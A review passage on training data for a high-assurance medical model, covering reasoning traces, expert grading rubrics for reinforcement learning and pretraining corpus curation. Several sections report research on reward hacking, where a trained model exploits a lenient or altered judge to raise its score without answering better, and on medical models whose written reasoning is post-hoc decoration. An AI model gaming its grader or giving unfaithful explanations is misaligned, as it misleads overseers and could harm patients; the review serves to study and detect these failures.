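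Some kinds of error in the training traces do lower a model's score. The researchers also had the larger model write traces full of invented formulas and false lemmas, and mixed them with traces that reached the right answer. Gemma 2B scored 18 per cent when a quarter of the mixture was flawed, about the same as when it was trained on human solutions. It scored 14 per cent when half was flawed and 8 per cent when all of it was.

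### Does the reasoning need to sound like the model?

Chandra and colleagues think human solutions work badly as training data because they are too different from what the model would write. A skipped step or unfamiliar notation makes the next token hard to predict. Training then has to change the model a lot to fit the author's habits, which may disrupt skills the model already had. On this view, training can focus on the reasoning when the trace is close to the model's own distribution.

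Their measurements partly fit this explanation. At the start of training, Gemma 2B's average loss was 0.86 on human solutions and 0.57 on the larger model's traces that reached the right answer. Paraphrasing also helped in every test that included it, but it lowered perplexity, a measure of how unexpected a text is to the model, only from 4.00 to 3.87. Such a small drop seems unlikely to explain Gemma 9B's seven-point gain by itself, and the paraphrases may simply have been clearer than the originals.

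Some existing results count against the hypothesis, because equally familiar traces led to very different scores. The wholly flawed traces had a starting loss of 0.59, almost the same as the right-answer traces, yet training on them gave a score of 8 per cent, compared with 23 per cent for the right-answer traces. Du and colleagues also trained their base model on thousands of solutions from Qwen2.5-32B-Instruct, a model of the same family and size that does not reason at length. These solutions should have been very familiar, but the trained model scored only 11 to 12 per cent. Familiarity could therefore explain why the volunteers' solutions did worse than an ordinary model's, but not why 50 traces from a reasoning model did so much better than either.

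A cleaner test would be to rewrite the same human solutions in several ways, some familiar to the model and some not, and check that each version keeps every step. If accuracy didn't rise with familiarity, that would be evidence against the hypothesis.

Pesaran Zadeh, Choi and colleagues (2026) came closer to such a test in *WEASEL*, which studied models that operate websites. They kept the demonstrated actions but replaced the accompanying reasoning with reasoning from Qwen3-8B, the model they were about to train. The model's success rate on unfamiliar websites was 21.2 per cent after training on its own reasoning, compared with 17.0 per cent after training on the original reasoning and 16.4 per cent without fine-tuning. The original reasoning was not necessarily human, so this is evidence about a mismatch in style between the reasoning and the model more than about experts.

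If a hospital did this with its doctors' decisions, the training set could pair real decisions with invented reasons, as can also happen when a model explains decisions from a chart.

### What a thousand examples can do

Training on either of two 2025 datasets, s1 and LIMO, produced strong mathematical reasoning with about 1,000 examples. The s1 team chose 1,000 hard problems from 59,000, and a model wrote the reasoning. According to Du and colleagues, a 32-billion-parameter model trained on this data beat OpenAI's o1-preview by up to 27 per cent on competition mathematics.

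A thousand traces of 4,000 tokens contain four million tokens, while pretraining uses trillions. So few tokens cannot cover much mathematics, so most of the knowledge must already have been in the base model. Other results support this. After training on just 20 traces, Du and colleagues' model scored 17.1 per cent, compared with 11.7 per cent for the specialised model. Wrong answers in the traces did no harm in that experiment, which would be strange if the traces supplied facts, and the smaller base models did not improve. The traces probably teach a way of working, such as trying an approach and checking it, that lets the model use what it has already learned. Whether that counts as a new ability depends partly on the definition.

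The same examples can help one model and harm another. In *Hint Tuning*, Fan, Li and colleagues (2026) trained four reasoning models on s1.1, a later version of s1 with traces from the reasoning model DeepSeek-R1. Three of the four had already learned from DeepSeek-R1, and their average scores on five mathematics tests rose by between 2.7 and 5.6 percentage points. The average for the fourth, Qwen3-4B-Thinking, fell from 59.3 to 51.4, although its score on a science test rose. The traces' unfamiliar style might have caused the fall, but this model was also the strongest before training and wrote about 40 per cent less afterwards, so it may instead have stopped reasoning too soon.

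*Data Recipes for Reasoning Models* describes more than 1,000 controlled experiments that the OpenThoughts project ran to study the choices behind larger datasets. In each experiment, the researchers changed one step, made 31,600 examples and trained the same 7-billion-parameter model on them. A model wrote every answer, even for questions that already had a human-written answer.

The choice of questions mattered a lot, with a gap of 17.2 points in average score between the best and worst sources of programming questions. Using two good sources of programming questions also worked better than using 16. Model-written questions could work as well as human-written ones. In mathematics, models trained on the best human-written and model-written sources scored 58.5 and 58.8 per cent on mathematics tests. The researchers tried many ways to filter out bad answers, but none gave a significant improvement.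 QwQ-32B was the strongest teacher model, producing better training data than DeepSeek-R1 even though it scored lower on the same tests.

Their final dataset had 1.2 million examples and raised the small model's score on a 2025 competition from 8 to 53 per cent. It also outperformed s1.1 and LIMO as training data for that model, so a thousand examples were not enough for it. This is consistent with Li and colleagues' point that a small set works only if the base model already has the skill. They add that larger sets matter when useful examples are rare, or when the data are meant for several models or subjects. Whether a problem is useful, or even hard, therefore depends on the model.

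For a sepsis alarm, this means a small set of intensivists' reasoning traces might work well if the base model has already learned plenty of intensive-care medicine, but hardly at all otherwise. The builders would have to test the base model first. The doctors might also contribute more by choosing the cases than by writing out every step.

### Where experts' reasoning did better

A teacher model may misread a medical image, whereas in mathematics the answer can be checked and a good model usually has all the information it needs. *S-Chain* (2025) trained medical image models on final labels alone, on reasoning from GPT-4.1, or on expert-annotated reasoning. Models trained on the expert reasoning outperformed those trained on GPT-4.1's by 4 to 5 per cent and those trained on labels alone by 10 to 15 per cent. Models trained on GPT-4.1's reasoning often repeated its hallucinations, describing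 things that were not in the image.

The experts in this comparison did more than write the reasoning. They also marked the relevant region of each image before describing and grading it, and those marks may account for much of the gain. That is still a good reason to use experts, since they supplied information the teacher model lacked. *Medical Reasoning in the Era of LLMs* (2025), a review, also warns that unverified traces from general-purpose models can teach reasoning that is fluent but illogical.

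Some teams take the reasoning from experts and the wording from a model. *MedCaseReasoning* (2025) started with published case reports, in which clinicians explain how they reached a diagnosis. The researchers extracted the stated reasons as a list, then had the model they were about to train join them into a trace without adding anything. Training on these traces improved the models' diagnoses and increased the share of the clinicians' reasons that they mentioned. It helped even a model already trained on synthetic medical reasoning, but the study did not compare human-written traces with model-written ones. *Reasoning Visual Language Model for Chest X-Ray Analysis* (2025) uses expert reasoning less directly, giving a model radiologists' recorded reasoning as examples for generating more training text.

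The case-report method looks like the best starting point for the sepsis alarm. It keeps each reason linked to the doctor who gave it and puts that reason in words the model can learn from easily. The intensivist should still read the result, because the model may have added something despite being told not to.

### Fine-tuning on expert dialogues

Zou and Xu (2026), in *Creative Quality Alignment*, trained Qwen2.5-7B on about 100 reasoning traces from their BC Protocol dialogues about fiction. Training took 12 passes over the traces and finished in under six minutes. Zou and Xu then gave the model 20 pairs of options for a decision in a story, each pair with one better option, and measured how much more the story's context favoured that option. This preference rose from 14.4 to 23.9 on their scale. There was no significant change on 20 pairs of factual questions.

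The result is weak evidence. Its *p*-value of 0.041 comes from a one-sided test, and Zou and Xu measured seven points in training before choosing which one to report. Only two of the seven had *p*-values below 0.05. A simple correction, multiplying the *p*-value by seven, would raise it to about 0.29, although this overcorrects because the measurements are related.

Zou and Xu did not ask the model to write anything. They argue that this was unnecessary because a language model uses the same probabilities to judge text and to produce it, so better judgement should mean better writing. But in their own tests, the model gave real continuations of published stories lower probabilities after training than before, which fits poorly with this argument. They attribute the drop to a general narrowing of the model's output. Factual texts did become less probable too, but the drop was larger for fiction.

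They also didn't train a comparison model on traces the expert wrote alone, or on traces from another model, so we can't tell from the experiment whether dialogue, or even expertise, made the difference. They postponed a test with 10, 30, 60 and 100 examples that would at least have shown whether more dialogue helps.

### What carries over to high-assurance systems

The evidence against human-written traces comes mainly from mathematics and programming, with models of up to 32 billion parameters. *On the Role of Reasoning Patterns in the Generalization Discrepancy* (2026) calls mathematics the standard testbed for reasoning models and leaves open whether its findings extend to programming or to agents. The ranking could reverse for a sepsis alarm, because no program can check its answers and the teacher model never saw the patient.

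Model-written traces are also harder to account for, because they come from another model whose own training data may be secret and which can pass on hidden traits through the text it writes. This weakens the assurance case even if the traces make the alarm more competent.

A model can also be accurate without being robust. The website experiment and Fan and colleagues' tests on programming and science measured performance on unfamiliar tasks, but neither compared reasoning written by humans with reasoning written by models. In *SARA*, Nguyen, Fleming and Le (2026) tested the robustness of written reasoning by disturbing the recordings given to five audio models, which had to detect fake speech and explain their verdicts. Under acoustic disturbances such as background noise, the models' reasons matched their verdicts 14.2 per cent less often on average. Linguistic attacks fooled the models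 more often but reduced the match by only 3.9 per cent, so the models gave coherent reasons for wrong verdicts.

It is also uncertain whether the written reasoning drives the answer at all. *Right Diagnoses, Decorative Reasoning* (2026) examined HuatuoGPT-o1-8B, a model trained specifically in medical reasoning. The model scored 0.53 for faithfulness, meaning how well its stated reasoning reflects what determines its answer, which is within the range expected by chance. Med42-8B, a medical model that writes much shorter reasoning, had the same score and was 11 percentage points more accurate. The audit found HuatuoGPT-o1's long reasoning traces consistent with explanations constructed after the answer was chosen. HuatuoGPT-o1 did do better on a measure of demographic fairness.

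The builders of a sepsis alarm could test whether its written explanations match what drives its risk score by using pairs of charts that differ only in lactate, as they would to test an intensivist's own account. If the alarm's explanation lists high lactate as the main reason but its risk score barely differs between the two charts, training has taught it to imitate an intensivist's writing but not how an intensivist makes decisions.

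## Training on experts' grading criteria: controlled experiments

Intensivists could also teach a model by writing the rubric that a grader applies during reinforcement learning, instead of writing answers. The model would then learn only from sentences it wrote itself, which avoids the mismatch in style that may have made human-written traces less effective.

The usual rubric is a list of yes-or-no questions, each about one thing, which *From Holistic Evaluation to Structured Criteria* (Chen, Han and colleagues, 2026) calls atomic criteria. Experts give each criterion a weight *w*. A judge, usually a language model, decides whether an answer meets it (*s* = 1) or not (*s* = 0). The reward is *r* = Σ *w*·*s*, the sum of the weights of the criteria the answer meets. If the weights add up to 1, the reward ranges from 0 to 1. GRPO, a common form of reinforcement learning, takes a group of answers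 to the same question and makes those that score above the group's average more likely.

### Nine out of ten, and fatal

Suppose a nurse asks what to do for a patient with suspected sepsis, and the rubric has ten criteria with a weight of 0.1 each. One answer recommends an antibiotic that can kill in combination with a drug the patient already takes. It fails the criterion to check for that interaction but meets the other nine, so it scores 0.9. A second answer catches the interaction but leaves out three minor points, so it scores 0.7. If the group contains only these two answers, training makes the dangerous one more likely.

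Builders can change the scoring in several ways.

| Scoring rule | Fatal answer | Safer answer | Blank answer |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ten equal weights | 0.90 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Interaction weighted 0.55, the rest 0.05 each | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0 |
| Equal weights with a veto | 0 | 0.70 | 0 |
| Equal weights, minus 1 for a dangerous combination | −0.10 | 0.70 | 0 |
| The same penalty, with credit for avoiding it | 0.45 | 0.85 | 0.50 |

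A heavier weight puts the first two answers in the right order but still ranks fatal advice above saying nothing. A veto sets the whole score to zero when an answer fails a critical criterion. But a group in which every answer fails provides no training signal. If the model misses the interaction nine times in ten, that will happen in 43 per cent of groups of eight (0.9⁸).

A penalty criterion subtracts points if an answer does something it must not do. *RubricRAG* (Dhole and Agichtein, 2026) reproduces a physicians' rubric from HealthBench for the case of a woman in labour at a rural health post. The rubric gives 10 points for explaining that staff will arrange an urgent transfer and subtracts 10 for advising someone to pull hard on the baby's head. Dangerous answers that incur the same penalty can still get different scores, so the model can learn from a group of them, but it may only learn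 to give fatal advice more thoroughly. *Autorubric* (Rao and Callison-Burch, 2026) raises any negative total to zero, which makes a large penalty work much like a veto.

The table's last row uses a formula from *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning* (Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues, 2026) that counts an avoided penalty as a point earned, so a blank answer gets half marks.

Builders should have a program apply the veto, because model judges tend to let an answer's other strengths outweigh a failed essential requirement. *RubricBench* (Zhang, Zhou and colleagues, 2026) describes a judge that identified such a failure but still chose the answer for its better explanation. The program will still fail to apply the veto if the judge wrongly reports that the answer checked for the interaction.

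### Surge AI's thousand prompts

In *ComplexConstraints and Beyond* (2026), Mehta, Panavas and colleagues at Surge AI describe in some detail how experts wrote rubrics for training. Surge AI sells expert-made data, so the researchers have a commercial interest in the result.

An expert wrote each of the 1,000 prompts, along with a reference answer. Before writing any criteria, the rubric's author read several models' answers and restated what the user wanted and why. Each rubric had 10 to 40 criteria. A second expert reviewed it, and a senior reviewer settled disagreements.

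The authors also calibrated each criterion by grading a reference answer by hand and checking whether the judge's verdict matched. If it didn't, they looked for ambiguity in the wording. For example, one criterion required a poet to avoid alliteration, and the judge counted "his heart" as a violation until the author defined the term. The authors then edited the reference answer so that the correct verdict changed, and checked that the judge's verdict changed too. For the sepsis rubric, this would mean deleting the sentence about the drug interaction from a good answer and checking whether the judge's verdict changes.

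Mehta and colleagues trained Qwen3-4B, a model with 4 billion parameters, on about 900 of the prompts and tested it on the rest. They also used two outside tests of how well models follow instructions.

| Test | What it counts | Before | After | Gain (points) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Held-out prompts | Average share of criteria met | 57.9% | 73.4% | 15.5 |
| AdvancedIF | Tasks passed | 28.2% | 36.6% | 8.4 |
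| MultiChallenge | Tasks passed | 41.1% | 51.2% | 10.1 |

The gains on outside tests are the better evidence, because other people wrote those tests. The model improved most at following instructions over a long conversation, although every training prompt was a single message. But these results come from one training run. Most prompts were about business writing, scheduling and similar office work. All criteria counted equally, so the experiment did not test vetoes or penalties.

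The study also lacked the controls that would show what the experts contributed. Mehta and colleagues did not train a copy of the model on machine-written rubrics for the same prompts, so the gain might have come from well-chosen prompts, or from training against any sensible checklist. They also did not train a copy on the experts' reference answers, although they had one for every prompt. They point to an earlier project that gained 6.7 points on AdvancedIF with machine-written rubrics, but acknowledge that it used a different model and training method.

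An average of 73 per cent is also far from high assurance. A model with an independent 95 per cent chance of meeting each of 20 criteria would meet all of them in only 36 per cent of answers. Mehta and colleagues report one measure of reliability, for a much larger model that they trained with expert rubrics in a simulated company. On an outside test of long tasks with software tools, the share of tasks it solved in all three attempts rose from 9.3 to 17.6 per cent.

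### Expert criteria against machine-written ones

Zhang and colleagues compared human and machine rubrics directly, though only for grading. They collected 1,147 pairs of answers in which people had preferred one answer, and measured accuracy as how often a judge using a rubric picked that answer. The best judges reached about 58 to 60 per cent with rubrics they wrote themselves and about 85 per cent with human ones. For most of the seven judges, the gap was close to 27 points. Having a model write more rubrics, or revise them, barely helped.

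One prompt was a question about what the savings will be on "120000 for 30 year". The human rubric required the answer to point out that the interest rate was missing and ask for it. The machine rubric checked the arithmetic, so it rewarded an answer based on an invented rate of 3 per cent. The gap was widest on safety questions, where one judge scored 25 per cent with machine rubrics and 91 per cent with human ones, largely because the machine rubrics did not require a refusal.

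A score of 25 per cent is worse than chance because Zhang and colleagues kept pairs likely to mislead a judge, such as those where the worse answer was longer or sounded more confident. The gap on ordinary questions is probably smaller, but high-assurance systems have to handle the misleading cases too.

Dhole and Agichtein tried to improve model-written rubrics by showing the model experts' rubrics for similar questions. They measured how closely the results matched physicians' HealthBench rubrics in wording and meaning. The share of physicians' criteria with no close match in the model's rubric fell from 56 per cent with no examples to 41 per cent with physicians' rubrics for 20 similar questions in the prompt. The share of the model's criteria that matched nothing in the physicians' rubric fell by about as much, although some of these unmatched criteria may have been sensible points the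 physicians had left out.

They also scored one physician-written answer to each question under both kinds of rubric. The rank correlation between the two sets of scores rose from 0.43 to 0.55. This correlation measures whether the rubrics agree on which questions had the better answers, but GRPO depends on the order of several answers to the same question.

In *Rubricon*, Tkachenko, Goh and colleagues (2026) at Handshake AI, another supplier of expert data, measured that order. Their method drafts five rubrics and keeps the one that best separates a strong model's answers from a weak model's. It then adds criteria for flaws the rubric misses and removes criteria that weak answers pass more often than strong ones. On four sets of professional, consumer and health questions, they ranked eight models' answers to each question by the machine's rubric and by the experts'. The average correlation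 between the two rankings was 0.428, compared with 0.393 for the best rival method. Perfect agreement would be 1, so the method narrows the difference between machine and expert rubrics but leaves most of it. The method also had some expert help, including physicians' example answers for the health questions.

Tkachenko and colleagues then trained a 9-billion-parameter model on HealthBench questions and graded it on 500 others using the physicians' rubrics. It scored 0.739 when trained on the team's own rubrics and 0.708 when trained on the rival's. The results omit the obvious comparison with a model trained on the physicians' rubrics, even though the team had trained on those rubrics earlier to choose their settings. They still advise having experts review and improve every machine-written rubric, which would take far less time than writing rubrics from scratch.

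### A hundred graded examples

In *Expert-Guided Rubrics as Dense Reward Signals for Reinforcement Learning in Non-Verifiable Domains*, Bansal, Amer and colleagues (2026) at the investment company Vanguard tested a cheaper way to use experts. They wanted a model to rewrite users' questions so that a search system would find the right documents. Experts graded about 100 rewrites from 0 to 2 and explained their grades. The researchers condensed the explanations into four weighted criteria: keep the user's intent (0.35), keep names and other key details (0.25), be specific (0.25) and write a clean query (0.15).

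The experiment used Natural Questions, a general-knowledge test, although its motivation was finance. The researchers held the model, data and training method fixed and changed only the reward. The figures measure how often the answer appeared in the top three documents.

| Reward | Answer in top three |
|---|---|
| No rewriting | 71.9% |
| Hit or miss | 68.0% |
| Graded search results | 71.9% |
| Graded search results plus expert rubric | 74.0% |

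The hit-or-miss reward did badly partly because 93.5 per cent of groups contained only identical scores, which provided no training signal. Grading the search results cut that share to about 59 per cent, but the rewritten questions still did no better than the originals. The rubric added about two points, and two outside judges that had not seen the rubric also preferred the resulting answers.

This is a well-controlled comparison of rewards, but a weak test of whether the experts' contribution helps. A language model might have suggested the same four criteria unaided, and Bansal and colleagues did not try a rubric written without the experts.

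### What the judge lets through

A judge's error rate on ordinary answers can understate its error rate during training, because training reinforces answers that the judge wrongly credits. Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model on medical questions with GPT-4o-mini as the judge, and checked its verdicts with three stronger models. Before training, GPT-4o-mini wrongly gave credit in about 10 per cent of its verdicts. The share of newly credited criteria that all three stronger models rejected rose from 39 per cent early in training to 65 per cent by the end. The trained model's HealthBench score peaked partway through and then lost a quarter of its gain, while the reward kept rising.

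This is reward hacking, in which a system raises its score without doing the task better. With a stronger judge, the share of false credit stayed between 15 and 21 per cent. Both judges made the same kinds of mistake, most often accepting an answer that met only half of a two-part criterion. A hospital should therefore split a criterion such as "check allergies and kidney function" into two.

Rubrics written by physicians don't prevent reward hacking if the judge has a weakness. In *Reproducing, Analyzing, and Detecting Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*, Wang, Hao and colleagues (2026) trained a model on HealthBench's rubrics with a judge they had altered to give a bonus to answers containing self-praise. The model's score fell from 42.8 to 36.1, whereas training with the normal judge raised it to 47.4. However, the bonus was large, and two of the eight combinations of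 weakness and dataset they tried produced no hacking.

Calibration reduces a judge's errors but doesn't eliminate them. Rao and Callison-Burch had a model grade students' chemistry answers, and giving it five graded examples raised its accuracy from 78.0 to 80.7 per cent. The examples corrected 54 verdicts but introduced 32 new errors. Physicians also disagree on more than a fifth of HealthBench verdicts, so no judge could agree with all of them.

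A better judge can't make up for criteria missing from the rubric. When Mahmoud and colleagues trained a model with the stronger judge, judges using the rubric preferred the trained model, but judges without it still preferred the original. The trained model's answers were more complete but less accurate and less concise. The rubrics came from an automated collection and contained no penalty criteria, so false statements lost no points. Whether expert rubrics with penalties would have prevented the decline is untested.

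Builders can at least watch for the problem. *Rubric Dropout* (2026) grades the model every 20 training steps with both the training judge and a stronger judge from another family. A growing gap between their scores is a warning, though a constant gap may only mean that one judge is more lenient.

### Criteria or demonstrations?

None of these experiments compares a model trained on experts' criteria with one trained on the same experts' answers. Shan and Shao (2026) point out in *A Survey on Rubric-Guided Reinforcement Learning for Language Models* that separate studies use different models, tests and training methods. Comparing results across studies therefore can't show which kind of training works better either.

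Some indirect evidence supports using criteria. In Dhole and Agichtein's test, the physicians' own answers earned an average of only 37 per cent of the points available under physicians' rubrics. Tkachenko and colleagues also found that these answers scored poorly, and declined to treat them as ideal. Physicians may leave out things when writing that they require when grading, like the surgeons who left out half of a procedure while teaching it. Or the rubrics may reward long answers that list every desirable point, when a short one would serve the patient better.

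Criteria can also be reused on any number of attempts, but they can only select among answers the model already produces. If the model never mentions the drug interaction, no answer can earn credit for it, and a few demonstrations would probably do more. The alarm's builders could check for such gaps by sampling a few dozen answers to each question before asking the intensivists for anything. They could then ask the doctors for demonstrations of the points the model never gets right, and for criteria on the points it gets right only sometimes.

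A direct comparison would be fairly easy to run. Half of a group of intensivists would write answers and the other half would write grading criteria, for the same questions and the same number of hours, and the builders would train a copy of one model on each set. Other doctors would have to compare the two models' answers without seeing the rubrics, since a test scored by rubric would favour the model trained on them.

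## Curated and web-scale pretraining compared

Demonstrations and rubrics both build on what a model already knows, and most of that comes from pretraining. If developers could replace the web text used in pretraining with expert-chosen material, an inspector would have far less unexplained text to worry about. Developers already select their web text heavily, but they disagree about how strict to be and what counts as quality.

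### From crawl to corpus

Most web text comes from Common Crawl, a non-profit organisation's archive of web pages. Li, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *CuraWeb*, counted how many pages survived each step on the way to an English corpus of two trillion tokens:

1. **Extraction.** A program separates the main text from menus, adverts and footers, and a classifier keeps the pages that are in English.
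2. **Exact deduplication.** Removing identical copies cut 184.9 billion pages to 41.4 billion. A blocklist of spam and adult sites left 39.1 billion.
3. **Rules.** Simple rules remove pages that are too short, for example, or have too many symbols. This left 34.2 billion.
4. **Quality classifier.** A small model scores each page for writing, coherence, completeness and safety. Removing pages with a low score on any of these left 23.2 billion.
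5. **Near-duplicate removal.** Comparing overlapping strings of words left 8.0 billion pages, and comparing meanings left 6.4 billion. The second comparison catches, for example, thousands of salary calculators that differ only in the name of the state.
6. **Mixture weights.** Each remaining page gets a weight that determines how often it appears in training. CuraWeb's weight is 60 per cent content value and 40 per cent difference from other pages. A page that scores 0.9 for value and 0.2 for difference gets 0.62, while one that scores 0.6 and 0.8 gets 0.68.

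Developers can then repeat pages during training or have a language model rewrite the poor ones. In *ReScraper*, Yu, Yan and colleagues (2026) trained a 0.6-billion-parameter model to do both extraction and cleaning. It removes menus and adverts, then keeps, edits, deletes or rewrites what is left.

Even the simple rules can remove valuable text. One common rule rejects pages with too few letters, which removes many pages of mathematics and could also remove a table of antibiotic doses. With the usual thresholds, step 3 would have kept only 12.7 billion pages. Yu and colleagues used a language model to review the pages that common rules rejected, and it classified 31 to 65 per cent of them as worth keeping, depending on the rule.

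### Where the definition of quality comes from

To build a quality classifier, developers collect examples of good and ordinary pages and train a small model to tell them apart. The classifier then scores billions of pages that nobody has read, so any bias in the examples affects the whole corpus.

To build FineWeb-Edu, a corpus released in 2024, the AI company Hugging Face had a language model rate about 460,000 web pages from 0 to 5 for educational value. The instructions emphasised school-level teaching so that highly technical pages would not dominate. The team then trained a classifier to reproduce the ratings and kept pages that it scored 3 or higher. A guideline on septic shock could therefore easily score lower than a children's page about germs.

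Li, Zhou and colleagues trained CuraWeb's classifier on GPT-4o's ratings of 500,000 pages. They also used the classifier to compare CuraWeb with four other corpora. FineWeb-Edu got the highest overall quality score, 0.61 against 0.52 for CuraWeb. But when they trained the same model on each corpus, the FineWeb-Edu version had the lowest average test score of the five. They attribute this to FineWeb-Edu's narrow coverage, since three subjects account for 48 per cent of its pages, compared with 26.5 per cent for the top three in CuraWeb.

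Both projects used a general-purpose language model to judge quality, so "high-quality data" in this research rarely means that a subject-matter expert approved the text.

### From RefinedWeb to DataComp-LM

Before 2023, many developers believed that a good model needed hand-picked sources such as books and research papers. RefinedWeb, from the Technology Innovation Institute in Abu Dhabi, contained only web pages, filtered with rules and thoroughly deduplicated. In a nearly direct comparison of the two approaches, models trained on RefinedWeb outperformed models trained on the Pile, a collection of 22 mostly hand-picked sources.

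Microsoft's phi-1, released the same month, seemed to support the opposite view, though only for short Python programs. The 1.3-billion-parameter model was trained on about 7 billion tokens, mostly code that a classifier had selected for its educational value. The rest were textbook passages and exercises written by GPT-3.5, which was itself trained on web data. Phi-1 solved about half the problems in a standard Python test, a remarkable score for its size. Phi-4, a general model released in December 2024, was trained on about ten trillion tokens. Roughly 40 per cent of them were model-written, and another 30 per cent were web pages or rewritten versions of them.

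DataComp-LM (DCLM), a 2024 project, made such comparisons fairer by fixing the pool of web pages, the training method and the tests, so that only the selection varied. Its best classifier used answers to instructions and popular posts from a Reddit forum where people explain things in simple terms as examples of good text, and these worked better than examples from Wikipedia. The researchers also had AI students and professors rate pages, and found that a filter's agreement with these ratings poorly predicted how useful its selection would be for training. Neither result involved experts in the pages' subjects, but both suggest that text people admire is not necessarily the best text for pretraining.

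### The 2026 pipelines

The newest pipelines tailor their processing more closely to each page. *DataOrchestra* (Huang, Wang and colleagues, 2026) uses a 1.7-billion-parameter model to choose a treatment for each chunk of up to about 1,000 tokens. The model can drop the chunk, leave it alone, delete lines, repair it or add explanations. The table compares each of the three 2026 projects with the strongest rival in its main comparison. The tests differ between projects, so scores are comparable only within a row.

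| Project | Model size | Training tokens | Strongest rival | Rival's score | New score |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| CuraWeb | 3B | 200B | DCLM | 46.3 | 48.1 |
| DataOrchestra | 0.5B | 20B | ProX (edits lines) | 39.1 | 40.0 |
| DataOrchestra | 1.5B | 20B | ProX | 41.1 | 42.4 |
| DataOrchestra | 7B | 30B | ProX | 45.7 | 47.7 |
| ReScraper | 0.4B | 8.2B | FineWeb's rules | 14.7 | 15.3 |
| ReScraper | 1.4B | 28.8B | UltraX (edits lines) | 26.2 | 27.3 |
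| ReScraper | 2.8B | 55.9B | DataOrchestra | 30.7 | 31.8 |

CuraWeb kept a lead of about two points over DCLM when both models trained on a trillion tokens. The gains are consistent but modest, and each team was testing its own method. At the smallest size, Huang and colleagues also tested a fixed pipeline that applied every cleaning step to each chunk it kept, then mixed the result with selected raw text. It scored 39.8, close to DataOrchestra's 40.0, but the cleaning took over 50% more computing. In Yu and colleagues' tests of the 1.4-billion-parameter model, DataOrchestra scored lower than the simpler UltraX.

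Some parts of these pipelines also contribute more than others. Removing CuraWeb's quality filter hardly changed the test scores, though it affected how much data the pipeline kept. Removing the comparison of meanings, or sampling pages uniformly, lowered the scores.

Rewriting all the training text can do harm. Huang and colleagues' 7-billion-parameter model scored 44.8 after training on raw text but 43.3 after training on text processed by a rewriting model called RePro, perhaps because rewriting makes the text less varied. Another method, ReWire, which has a model expand on the text, lost information and added false statements more often than RePro, yet did comparatively well on some knowledge tests. This is worrying for a high-assurance system, because the test scores would not reveal the lost information or the false statements.

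AI agents can now design the data selection too. *Can Generalist Agents Automate Data Curation?* (Kang, Li and colleagues, 2026) describes coding agents that chose 10,000 training examples from a pool of 665,000 images with text. The best agent's selection produced 59 per cent of the improvement from the whole pool. But the best of ten random selections produced 45 per cent, so most of the benefit didn't depend on careful choice.

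### Why the best filter depends on compute

A strict filter leaves fewer unique tokens, so a long training run has to repeat them. A common rule of thumb is 20 training tokens per parameter, or 20 trillion for a model with a trillion parameters. DCLM's filtered corpus has about 3.8 trillion tokens, so the model would go through it more than five times. *A Bitter Lesson for Data Filtering* (Mohri, Duchi and Hashimoto, 2026) cites earlier work that found diminishing returns after about four passes.

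Yu and colleagues show the effect on a smaller scale. They cleaned the same pool of 17.7 billion tokens in different ways. Each table cell gives the number of passes through the cleaned text, followed by the model's score on 22 tasks, where 0 is guessing and 100 is perfect.

| Model and training tokens | Raw text (17.7B unique) | C4's rules (5.1B) | RefinedWeb's rules (7.0B) | ReScraper (7.4B) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
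| 0.4B, 8.2B tokens | 0.5 passes: 13.3 | 1.6 passes: 13.7 | 1.2 passes: 12.6 | 1.1 passes: 15.3 |
| 1.4B, 28.8B tokens | 1.6 passes: 22.5 | 5.7 passes: 21.4 | 4.1 passes: 25.3 | 3.9 passes: 27.3 |
| 2.8B, 55.9B tokens | 3.2 passes: 28.0 | 11.0 passes: 24.1 | 7.9 passes: 30.1 | 7.5 passes: 31.8 |

Cleaning with the rules from C4, an older corpus, was slightly better than no cleaning for the smallest model but four points worse for the largest, which went through the surviving text eleven times. Repetition doesn't explain everything, because what a filter removes matters as well as how much it removes. RefinedWeb's rules did worse than raw text at the smallest scale but better at the other two, even after nearly eight passes.

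Mohri and colleagues asked whether developers need filters at all. They took a random sample of 670 million tokens from Common Crawl and applied five filters, which kept between 2.1 and 50.4 per cent of it. They trained models of several sizes on each version, including the unfiltered one, until they got the best result. The smallest model, with 15 million parameters, did better with most of the filters than without them. Models with 330 million parameters or more eventually did better on the unfiltered sample than on any of the filtered versions. The researchers measured how well each model predicted text from three cleaner collections, so the unfiltered data helped even with predicting educational writing.

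Larger models also tolerated deliberately corrupted data. When Mohri and colleagues added pages with randomly shuffled words, a 330-million-parameter model eventually improved in most versions of the test. Shuffled pages still show which words tend to appear together, such as "Paris" and "France".

The larger the pool of text, the more training a model needs before raw text gives better results than filtered text. A billion-parameter model trained on raw text needed about one pass through a 670-million-token sample to do better than with RefinedWeb's filters, but about ten passes through a 10-billion-token sample. For DCLM's full pool of 240 trillion tokens, Mohri and colleagues predict that raw text would overtake filtered text at around 10³⁰ arithmetic operations. The largest training runs they cite used about 5 × 10²⁶, or 2,000 times fewer. The prediction extends a trend to a pool 24,000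 times larger than any they tested, so it could be far off.

*Language Models Improve When Pretraining Data Matches Target Tasks* (2025) found a more gradual version of the same trend. Its method ranks pages by their similarity to examples from tests that developers care about. In a pool that had already passed RefinedWeb-style rules, the best share to keep rose from the top 3 per cent in small runs to a predicted 10 per cent at 10²³ operations. For Nemotron-CC, a corpus from Nvidia, the prediction was 30 per cent. If the trend in the first pool continued, developers should keep about a third of it in runs of 5 × 10²⁶ operations and nearly all of it at 10³⁰.

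None of this shows that false statements are harmless. Mohri and colleagues expect a model to learn that "the capital of France is Copenhagen" if it reads that often enough, but they argue that such text is rare in the crawl. For questions on medical genetics, they found about twelve pages supporting the right answer for every page contradicting it. That ratio may be enough for a high average score, but an inspector of a sepsis alarm would want to know which facts the contradicting pages got wrong.

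### Using only openly licensed text

Developers can also restrict a corpus by legal status. *The Common Pile v0.1* (Kandpal, Lester and colleagues, 2025) is an eight-terabyte collection of public-domain and openly licensed text, including research papers, government documents, old books and computer code. The project trained two 7-billion-parameter models, called Comma, one on one trillion tokens and the other on two trillion. Both performed about as well as Llama 1 and Llama 2, Meta's 2023 models of the same size, which were trained with similar amounts of computing power but used unlicensed text.

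Comma did well on tests of academic knowledge and programming, but worse on some tests of everyday common sense, probably because people seldom attach an open licence to blog posts and other writing about ordinary life. Newer models of Comma's size have trained on more than ten times as many tokens and score much higher. Matching that token count with openly licensed text would require heavy repetition.

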